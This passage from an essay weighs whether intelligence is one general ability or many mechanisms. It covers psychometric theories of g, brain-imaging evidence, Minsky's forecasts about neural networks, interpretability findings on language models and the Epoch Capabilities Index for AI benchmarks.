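- Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps it.

Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each process ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. One simulation used 16 processes with an average limit of 3, and each M was 0.05. A person with average limits would end with every process at 12, because 3 + (15 × 0.05 × 12) = 12. Raising one process's limit by 1 would raise its final level by about 1.14 and the final level of each of the other 15 by about 0.19.

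Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose mental processes helped one another grow. Each process had its own limit, and the limits were uncorrelated. The final levels of the processes still correlated at about 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted them well, even though one person could do well because of an unusually high limit for memory and another because of an unusually high limit for language. When the researchers removed the mutual help and made the limits correlated, the results looked almost the same.

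Mutualism is easier to test when researchers follow people over time. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning about visual patterns, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a theory based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. They also used a simulation to show that such data could have favoured the other theories if those had been correct.

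This is fairly strong evidence that abilities help one another, but no experiment varied people's vocabularies, so an unmeasured influence such as schooling could have contributed. It also doesn't show how much of the positive manifold comes from mutual help.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway published their own theory, *process overlap theory*, in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes, but they single out *executive processes* as the most important. These processes keep a person's attention on the task and protect information from distraction. A vocabulary test and a mental rotation test need different specialised processes, but a person whose attention wanders will do badly at both.

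Their evidence comes partly from research on *working memory*, the system that keeps information available while a person does something else. Remembering a list of words tests short-term memory. Reading a series of sentences and remembering the last word of each also tests working memory, because the person has to read and remember at once. Scores on the second kind of task predict intelligence better than scores on the first, and its verbal and spatial versions correlate more strongly with each other than those of the first do.

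In Thomson's model, the bonds' contributions add up, so strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. In process overlap theory, a weak executive process is a bottleneck. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that other processes in the same domain can compensate for a weak specialised process, but not for a weak executive one.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a person solves a verbal problem only if attention holds and vocabulary is good enough. If attention holds 95 per cent of the time, improving the chance that vocabulary is good enough from 50 to 90 per cent raises the success rate from about 48 to 86 per cent. If attention holds only 30 per cent of the time, the same improvement raises it from 15 to 27 per cent. Specialised abilities make less difference to people with weak executive processes, so their scores on different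 tests should be more alike.

Psychologists find that tests correlate more strongly among people of lower ability. They also find that people's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best ones, which makes sense if g mostly reflects lapses. These findings fit the theory well, but Kovacs and Conway designed it to explain them. A better test was their new prediction that the difference in correlations between people of low and high ability would be larger for working memory than for short-term memory, which their later data supported.

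Executive processes resemble Minsky's managers, such as the B-brain that stops pointless repetition whatever the task. So process overlap theory gives some support to the suspicion that the general part of the mind is its management. But Kovacs and Conway think a group of largely independent control processes does the managing, not a single manager. They call this group "an executive committee", a phrase borrowed from the psychologist Alan Baddeley. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* likewise denies that any one process is necessary for every item on every test.

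### g as a real cause

Jensen thought that g was a source of the differences in people's performance. On this view, g is like temperature. If we put several cheap thermometers in each of several rooms, their readings will correlate because temperature affects them all, and a factor analysis of the readings will recover the temperature. Kovacs and Conway instead compare g to socioeconomic status, an index that combines income, education and social standing but doesn't cause them. If they are right, g only summarises people's test scores.

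Supporters of a causal g can point out that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts educational attainment, performance at work and health. This is good evidence that g is not an accident of one set of tests, but it does not show that g is a cause, since an index can also be stable and predict well. In Thomson's model, for example, the total scores on two different sets of 20 tests would correlate at about 0.95 if every test used half the bonds.

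The causal view is open to doubt, though not disproved, because nobody has established what the cause is. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells, among other things. All of these probably matter, but as van der Maas, Kan and colleagues point out, researchers still don't agree on the origin of g after a century of work.

Deary and colleagues (2016) suggest a compromise in *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*. They think g might be an index at the level of biology, because it sums up many different features of the brain, but is probably a real cause at the level of psychology. This is close to treating intelligence as a property like engine power.

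More correlations from a single round of testing are unlikely to settle which explanation is right. In the simplest case, where every process helps every other equally, mutualism implies the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Experiments that change one ability would be more informative. If researchers improved people's vocabulary and those people's reasoning later improved, that would favour mutualism over a common cause. Process overlap theory predicts that improving people's control of attention would raise their scores on many tests, with the largest gains among those whose control had been weakest.

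Such experiments are difficult because skills seldom transfer far. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues say that transfer during development is often weak and limited to related abilities. Mutualism needs only weak links between abilities, so an experiment would have to be large enough to detect them.

Young children could provide another test. If abilities begin independently and then strengthen one another, the correlations between them should start low and grow. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism on the ground that g is already stable from age three, but van der Maas and Kan rejected the premise of his argument. Each explanation may also be partly right. Tests could share executive processes, abilities could strengthen one another, and general health could affect the whole brain.

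### Evidence from the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for g in the *multiple-demand network*, a set of regions mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. If this network worked as a unit, it would be a good candidate for a general faculty.

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), Adam Hampshire, Adrian Owen and two colleagues argued that intelligence does not work as a unit. They scanned 16 people during 12 tasks, including remembering digits, rotating shapes and verbal reasoning, and found two brain networks, which they associated with memory and reasoning. They also analysed test scores from a larger group and found factors that corresponded to these networks.

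Hampshire and Owen (2014) report in *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'* that, across the 12 tasks, activity in a region around the front of the right insula, a fold deep in the brain, correlated at 0.91 with activity in the matching region on the left. The right insula region's correlation with a frontal region of the other network, also on the right, was only 0.06. They also found that the way the tasks used the networks predicted the pattern in the test scores better than any of 1,000 random rearrangements did.

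Their critics, led by Richard Haier, replied that researchers can *rotate* factors, that is, describe the same data with a different set of factors that fits equally well. The choice between one general factor and two separate ones is then a matter of judgement. Hampshire and Owen answered that anatomy helps settle the choice, because the brain's networks occupy different places. They also found that the largest component in the brain data had no significant correlation with the largest one in the test scores. In *Yes, but flaws remain* (2014), Haier, Karama and colleagues still objected to the factor analysis, the sampling and the restricted range of the data.

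The anatomical argument is reasonable, but 12 tasks are too few to show that two networks are independent. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true one of about 0.6. Both sides agree that finding two networks would not refute a single g, because people with one efficient network might tend to have another. The scans mainly show which parts of the brain the tasks use, and 16 people are too few to learn much about why people differ. Discover's *How Intelligent is IQ?* adds that if every task needs both memory and reasoning, the sum of the two still works as a g score. Basketball players need to be both tall and agile, and a coach can measure aptitude for basketball even though it is not a single trait.

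Studies that compare more people have not found a single source of g either. Hearne, Mattingley and Cocchi (2016), in *Functional brain networks related to individual differences in human intelligence at rest*, analysed brain scans of 317 people at rest. Differences in intelligence were related to interactions between the frontal and parietal network and the *default-mode network*, which is usually more active at rest. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (2019) concludes that general intelligence depends on many regions, and gives typical correlations with brain measures of 0.15 to 0.35. Squared, these correlations mean that each measure accounts for only about 2 to 12 per cent of the differences in intelligence between people. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 for brain size, which would account for 16 per cent.

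Recent work has not changed this picture much. The 2024 study *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns* relates g to how connections across the brain change over time, not to one region. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025), responding in *Those Evenings of the Brain* to a proposal for a molecular biology of intelligence, described themselves as still "tramping 'toward' that goal". The evidence so far fits many small causes better than one large one, although a cause that slightly affected the whole brain would be hard to find with these methods.

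### Differences between people and the parts of a mind

Even if researchers found a single cause of g, that would not show that the mind has a single faculty, because the general factor describes differences between people, whereas Minsky's theory describes the parts of one person's mind. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to infer from one general factor that the brain has one module for general intelligence. A psychologist could know how people do arithmetic without knowing why some do it better than others. Conversely, knowing that practice explains much of the difference between chess players would reveal little about how anyone chooses a move.

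If everyone had identical minds and identical test scores, there would be no variation to produce correlations or g, but people would still be able to reason, speak and plan. Factor analysis likewise cannot detect any mechanism that works equally well in everyone. Such mechanisms probably include much of what Minsky most wanted to explain, such as how people recognise a chair or walk around without bumping into things.

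Suppose a hundred factories each have dozens of different machines that make shoes, clocks and furniture. The machines are the same in every factory, but some factories have a more reliable electricity supply. Those factories would produce more of everything, and a statistician who looked only at output would find a strong general factor. The factor would have a single, real cause, the electricity supply, but someone who wanted to understand how shoes are made would still have to study the machines.

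Spearman's later idea that g was a kind of mental energy is a theory of this sort. Faster nerve cells or better general health could have the same effect on a mind with hundreds of different mechanisms. So Minsky's view of the mechanisms is compatible with a strong, causal g. He could not accept the further claim that the cause of g itself solves the problems, which test scores cannot establish.

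The correlations give people a good reason to keep using the word "intelligence" about one another. The word helps them predict how someone will do on a test that person has never taken. The predictions are rough, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in scores, and they are less useful for the people we most readily call intelligent. Abilities vary more independently among people with high scores, so Kovacs and Conway think separate scores for separate abilities are especially informative for them.

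## Whether one learning method has refuted Minsky

Minsky expected people to build intelligent machines by combining many devices of their own design. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and their designers built in hardly any such devices. They chose a general structure, collected an enormous amount of text, and used a few general training methods to adjust billions of numbers. If that is enough to produce a machine that holds conversations, writes programs and proves theorems, Minsky may seem to have been wrong that intelligence needs many mechanisms.

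A machine could acquire all its abilities through one learning rule and still work by many different mechanisms. Whether the things it can do amount to one ability is a separate question. Minsky's forecasts about neural networks mostly concern the learning rule, and they are the easiest part of his view to check.

### What Minsky expected of neural networks

The units of a neural network send signals to one another along connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next, and the network learns by changing its weights. Minsky had built such a machine himself, so he judged the idea from experience.

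In 1961 Minsky contrasted research on networks with research on artificial intelligence. Network researchers wanted to see how far a machine could get with little built in at the start, while artificial intelligence researchers used everything they knew to build the most powerful programs they could. Minsky expected that networks, which he called "minimal-structure systems", would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs at solving problems, but he thought they might be useful as components.

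Minsky later became more even-handed. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), he criticised both camps. *Symbolic* programs reason step by step from explicit statements and rules. He thought they were too rigid, because a logical rule applies only when its conditions match exactly, and everyday situations often match only approximately. *Connectionist* systems, which are neural networks, were better at approximate matches but poor at pursuing goals and at working out the structure of sentences. He wanted machines that combined the two, so that a machine stuck on one way of representing a problem could switch to another.

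He gave several reasons why networks would not be enough by themselves:

- A trained network can do only what it has learned, and a different task would generally require a complete change of weights.
- A network without enough short-term memory cannot handle structures within structures, such as a clause inside another clause, because each level needs the same units.
- Other systems cannot get at the knowledge in a network's weights. Minsky considered this opacity the most serious problem, and expected it to slow learning and eventually limit how hard a problem a network could solve.

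He added that, for all anyone knew, networks might be large enough for practical purposes before they reached that limit. He also accepted that one huge network could in principle learn everything, since the brain came from a single long search by evolution. But that search had taken a billion years and octillions of lives.

Minsky was more pessimistic in the 2005 drafts of *The Emotion Machine*. In the chapter on consciousness, he thought that something like neural networks probably underlies most of what the brain does, but denied that such networks could manage "more reflective tasks". His example was an arch made of three blocks. A symbolic description can state that one block *supports* another, and a program can use that to predict that the top block will fall if somebody removes a support. A weight in a neural network gives only the strength of a connection, not what the connection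 means, so it would be hard for other parts of the mind to use.

In *Part VI. Common Sense* (Minsky, 2005), an imaginary entrepreneur suggests that a machine could learn from the World Wide Web. Minsky objects that text leaves out what everybody knows. In his example, Mary wonders whether Jack would like a kite for his party, then shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Any reader realises that Mary has no money for a present, but people rarely write down that coins rattle. An imaginary programmer later suggests building very large neural networks, or machines that collect huge libraries of statistics. Minsky expects that they would "never develop much cleverness" unless somebody added higher, reflective levels.

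### How the forecasts turned out

The 1961 forecast was wrong. Large neural networks now lead in language, programming and mathematics, and no program that people wrote rule by rule comes close to their range. These networks have also become ordinary research tools. Li and Subramani (2026), who examined the internal workings of language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used one AI tool to write the code for their graphs and another model, Claude Fable 5.1, to review their manuscript.

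A language model is first trained to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). A computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

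This is a form of hill-climbing, the method that Minsky doubted could lead to a general problem-solver. He did see its attraction in 1961, since the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable values. But he worried that small changes would usually make no difference, and he was right about Friedberg's program, which either succeeded or failed. A language model receives a much more informative signal, because almost any change in its weights makes the correct next token at least slightly more or less probable.

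The doubt that common sense could be learned from text also proved wrong. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 kinds of task. Some concerned everyday physics, such as whether things float, dissolve or topple over, and others concerned people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The models averaged 81 per cent on the physical tasks and 85 per cent on language tasks such as grammatical agreement. None was among the strongest models of 2026.

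Minsky was right that writers leave out common knowledge, but that knowledge still affects what they write next. A story in which a piggy bank makes no sound when shaken is more likely to continue with a search for money than with a trip to the kite shop. A network can therefore predict such stories better if it represents the fact that a silent bank is empty, even if no sentence in its training data states it.

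The 1990 claim about changing tasks has not held up either, since each of the six models did all 46 tasks with the same weights, and the researchers only had to change the text to switch tasks.

Minsky's diagnosis of what networks lacked was better than his forecasts. He wrote in 1990 that enough short-term memory would easily fix networks' trouble with structures inside structures. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a type of network with *attention* layers that bring in information from earlier in the text, including the model's own output, so the text serves as a kind of short-term memory. Engineers therefore had to supply something close to what he said was missing, and the successful networks do not have minimal structure. This is only a partial defence of him, because attention layers contain no knowledge of grammar or arithmetic before training.

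Minsky was also right that neural networks are opaque. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that the company's developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do, because models learn their own strategies in training. Networks have still learned to solve very hard problems despite this opacity.

Minsky's proposal to combine symbolic and connectionist methods has had a mixed outcome. Language models now often use symbolic tools such as calculators, search tools and programs that check proofs. But Minsky thought the primate brain might have evolved symbolic systems to supervise its more primitive networks, whereas in current AI systems the network usually controls when a symbolic tool is used.

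### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general methods comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning from rewards. Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes building in what they know about the problem the obvious way to improve a program. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use more of it does better.

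Sutton drew on four histories:

- In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out to massive search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with search and learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
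- In computer vision, networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

In 1961 Minsky warned that faster hardware alone would not solve problems like chess. Even if every particle in the galaxy worked as part of one parallel computer, searching all the paths through a game would take impossibly long. The program that later beat Kasparov did not search all the paths, so its win is compatible with his warning. Minsky was right that a program needs some way to avoid exhaustive search, but he underestimated how much a program could achieve with a lot of search and relatively little insight.

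Sutton's examples are good evidence about how to build AI systems, though he picked them to illustrate his point. They also involve more than one method, since he says both search and learning keep improving with more computation. And he accepts that modern vision networks have some built-in structure, including *convolution*, which applies the same small detector all over an image.

Sutton's essay does less to challenge Minsky's picture of the mind. Its second lesson is that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Minsky would have agreed. In 1990 he complained that AI researchers wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible, when they should have taken biology as their model. But Minsky wanted designers to work out many of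 the mind's mechanisms themselves, whereas Sutton wanted them to build only the methods that would find those mechanisms.

Sutton has been right so far on that practical question. His argument does not easily apply to people, because a child cannot rely on computation getting cheaper. Minsky believed that a human baby starts with intricate ways of learning, and suggested that anyone who disagreed should try teaching a kitten to read. Language models learn from far more text than any child encounters, so their success doesn't show that a child could learn without starting with those abilities.

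### Arithmetic by many small rules

Researchers can now look for the mechanisms that training produces. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". A model might have memorised the answers or learned a general procedure, like the column arithmetic children learn at school.

The researchers used *activation patching* to find out which parts of a model mattered. They ran the model on one arithmetic problem, replaced one part's activity with its activity during a different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. They used 100 problems for each of the four operations to find the important parts, and another 100 to test them.

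In Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, a few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the sum. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these sums. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 per cent of that layer's neurons, were enough to produce the answer.

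Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions whose answer was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those that end in 8. Many numbers have their scores raised by one or two of these neurons, but only 158 is raised by all three.

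Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because other rules still supported the correct answer. In the one model whose training they could follow, the model already relied mainly on these rules at the earliest stage they examined.

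This looks very much like Minsky's account of how people judge distance, in which a reliable ability comes from many clues that can each fail. The network does even subtraction this way, which is striking because a single exact procedure exists. But Minsky also thought that a mind needs managers to decide which method to trust. Here no manager chooses among the rules, and the network adds their contributions together.

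The number of mechanisms in a bag of heuristics is also debatable, since it depends on the level of description. Someone could count hundreds, because the rules differ in content, or only one, because every neuron detects a pattern and raises some scores. Minsky's frames, censors and difference-engines differ from one another much more than these neurons do.

The study has other limits. The researchers chose the categories of rule by looking at the neurons, so they may have missed patterns that people find hard to recognise. Llama3-8B also treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it cannot easily work digit by digit. A model that reads separate digits, or writes out its working, might use something closer to the school procedure.

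### Two routes to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so they used 30 million *features*, which often correspond to recognisable concepts, to build a substitute for parts of the model. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their findings by changing activity in the original model.

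In one case, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its answer, "Austin", depended partly on two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut that bypassed Texas also contributed to the original answer, so the model used two methods at once for a very short prompt.

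In another case, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing them or adding a different word changed how the line ended. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

These results count against what Minsky wrote in 2005. The activity that represents Texas consists of numbers, yet later parts of the network can use it to find the state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues also saw signs of primitive circuits that help the model distinguish what it has learned from what it has not. This is a modest kind of reflection, but Minsky had expected numerical networks to be unsuited to any.

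The results also support Minsky's belief in many mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are selected from those successes. These cases show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how common they are.

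### Specialised neurons and shared parts

A few striking cases cannot show whether a model has separate mechanisms for different kinds of thinking. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) sets out three possibilities. Different abilities could depend mainly on one shared resource, on specialised mechanisms, or on widely distributed activity from which the system selects what a task needs.

Han and colleagues found considerable specialisation among neurons. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in the answer. They compared the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest estimated contributions to each task. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks from the same domain and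 3.0 per cent between tasks from different domains.

They also disrupted the top neurons for one task and measured how accuracy fell on the others:

| Neurons disrupted | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
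| Average over all task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Tasks in one domain tend to share vocabulary, which might explain part of the pattern. Han and colleagues therefore checked GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks. It showed a separation between language and everything else but not among the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary is probably not the whole explanation.

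Nobody designed these divisions, and nothing in training rewarded the models for using fewer neurons. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the divisions arise because a change that improves one skill can damage another if both depend on the same neurons. Minsky gave almost the same reason in 2005 for the brain's separate centres. He argued that the more a system's parts interact, the more likely any change is to have serious side effects, so it helps to divide the system into parts that can change separately. If Han and colleagues' explanation is correct, Minsky was right about why a mind needs parts but wrong to think that designers would have to provide them.

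They also claim that the models' organisation mirrors the brain's. This claim is less secure, because they had no brain data for many of the tasks and assigned those tasks to brain networks on general grounds. They linked logic to the multiple-demand network, but *Logical subspace in LLMs* cites recent evidence that the human brain has a separate network for abstract formal reasoning.

Li and Subramani's results give more support to shared machinery. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with two to four billion weights. For each task they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of parts responsible for the model's performance. They searched among attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, and also at the smaller scale of individual neurons.

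With their main method, disabling a task's own large-scale circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. At this scale, the models seem to use much the same machinery for every task. For individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, so they were much more specific to their tasks.

Both findings can be true because a block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but hardly any of the same neurons. Some mechanisms probably are shared, though. In one model, all six circuits had 17 parts in common, including three attention heads, two of which picked out the relevant words whatever the task was. Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the Anthropic research, that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

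Other work on attention heads also found both patterns. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two ways of prompting a model to do the same task shared 73 per cent of one type of head. Similar tasks shared many of these heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) identifies small, specialised sets of heads for eight functions, including retrieving information, logic and calculation. A shared head may do different things for each task, so counting shared heads can overstate how much machinery the tasks have in common.

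The methods are a reason for caution. Han and colleagues compared pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which makes general machinery easy to miss because a neuron that does the same necessary work for both problems would receive no credit. The choice of method can also affect the circuit found more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits, and measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. At the larger scale, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

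Even single tasks were less unified than their names suggest. A neuron that mattered for one example of a task usually did not matter for most of the others. If each task had one small mechanism, the same neurons should have mattered in most examples. This fits the bag of heuristics, in which the model uses different rules for different sums.

### What a single learning rule settles

Modern training is close enough to a single learning method to refute the strong claim that no one process could produce a mind's varied abilities. Training has several stages, and people design the network's structure, but neither resembles the separate devices that Minsky expected programmers to combine. In 1990 he conceded that one huge network could in principle learn everything, but he underestimated how practical this would be.

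The best present evidence suggests that training produces many specialised neurons and rules, along with some parts that serve a wide range of tasks. This is closer to Minsky's picture than to a single faculty, but it doesn't confirm his theory of what the parts are. None of these studies tested for K-lines, censors or managers, and they examined models that are smaller or older than the best ones of late 2026. A larger model might have more specialised parts or rely more on general ones.

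Counting a model's mechanisms cannot show whether it has one general ability. The four groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found could improve together whenever a developer trains a larger model on more data, or they could improve at different rates, leaving a model excellent at formal reasoning and mediocre at social reasoning. To find out, researchers have to compare the scores of many models on many tasks.

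### Teams of AI agents

AI developers now also run teams of agents, which divide up a job and send one another messages. Minsky's society of mind was also made up of agents, but his were simple, unlike one another and not intelligent. A typical AI team is many copies of one model with different instructions, and each copy could attempt the whole job alone. Such a team cannot explain intelligence in the way Minsky wanted, because every member already has the abilities that need explaining.

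The copies also lack the variety that Minsky valued. In his theory, specialised agencies develop their own internal languages and use one another without understanding how the others work. Copies of one model have the same weights and usually communicate in ordinary language. A majority vote reduces error when the voters fail independently, but if three copies always make the same mistakes, their vote is no better than one copy's answer. Real copies differ somewhat because they receive different instructions and their words are selected partly at random, so a team can still catch some errors.

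A system that combines different models with a search engine and a proof checker is closer to what Minsky had in mind, because its components can fail in different ways. But most of the variety he wrote about would still be inside each model, among parts too simple to do the job alone.

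## Whether one number can describe an AI system's capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives leading AI models a single score for general capability, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score like this could describe a model well even if the model contains hundreds of mechanisms, just as a figure in kilowatts describes an engine, but only if the model's abilities tend to rise and fall together.

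### How the index works

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. Weak models all score close to zero on it, and within a few years or even months the strong ones all score close to 100 per cent. The method behind the index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joins many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. It is a *single-scalar model*, meaning that it gives each AI system one number for its overall capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

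score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

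Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande, a set of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its expected score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83 per cent. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 93 per cent. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score about 3 and 65 per cent. The same gap in capability produces a much larger gap in scores on the harder test.

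Researchers estimate capability and difficulty by having a computer search for the values whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A takes only an easy benchmark and scores 50 per cent. Model B scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 50 per cent on a hard one, and model C takes only the hard one and scores 88 per cent. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, B is two units above A and C is two units above B. C should therefore score about 98 per cent on the easy benchmark, and A about 12 per cent on the hard one.

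Ho and colleagues fitted 253 numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The units are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would give the same predictions. Epoch AI set its two reference models at 130 and 150 for convenience. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaced the original fitting method with one that estimates uncertainty better.

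Ho and colleagues admit that assuming one number captures a model's capability is an oversimplification, but they wanted to find out how well the simplest version would work.

### The evidence for one dimension

One number can describe much of an AI system's capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. People's scores on mental tests show the same pattern, called a positive manifold. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, though it gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. If all the scores on 17 benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the first principal component would account for about 75 per cent of the variance, compared with typically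 40 to 60 per cent for human tests.

Other samples show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024), according to Krakauer, studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred the term "achievement" for what the factor measures, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to reason about new problems. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's own figure is 90 per cent, but it is based on only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) gives about half of the variance for a more varied set of benchmarks that includes video, games and using a computer.

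A single number also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Someone who knows a model's scores on ten benchmarks can therefore make a decent guess at its score on an eleventh, provided that enough other models have been tested on it.

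They also compared their estimates with *time horizons*, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The capability estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. So combining benchmarks seems to capture something that most single benchmarks measure less well.

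The number is also useful for following trends. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks removed, the rate usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. They also checked whether developers had inflated the results by training for particular tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that major developers report than on others. This difference equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

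### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and the developer has to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers work on all of those abilities.

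The program AlphaGo mastered Go but could do nothing else, whereas early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at one language task after another.

A third possibility is that the scores rise together largely because researchers compare old, small models with new, large ones. Spearman adjusted his pupils' examination ranks for age, since older children do better at most subjects. Epoch AI made no such adjustment when calculating its median of 0.73, although the models differ enormously in size and amount of training data.

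Two benchmarks that test unrelated skills can still correlate strongly if newer models tend to score higher on both. Suppose release date contributes a variance of 400 to each score, and the model's ability at the skill being tested contributes 100. The correlation between the benchmarks is then 400/500 = 0.8, but among models released in the same month it is zero.

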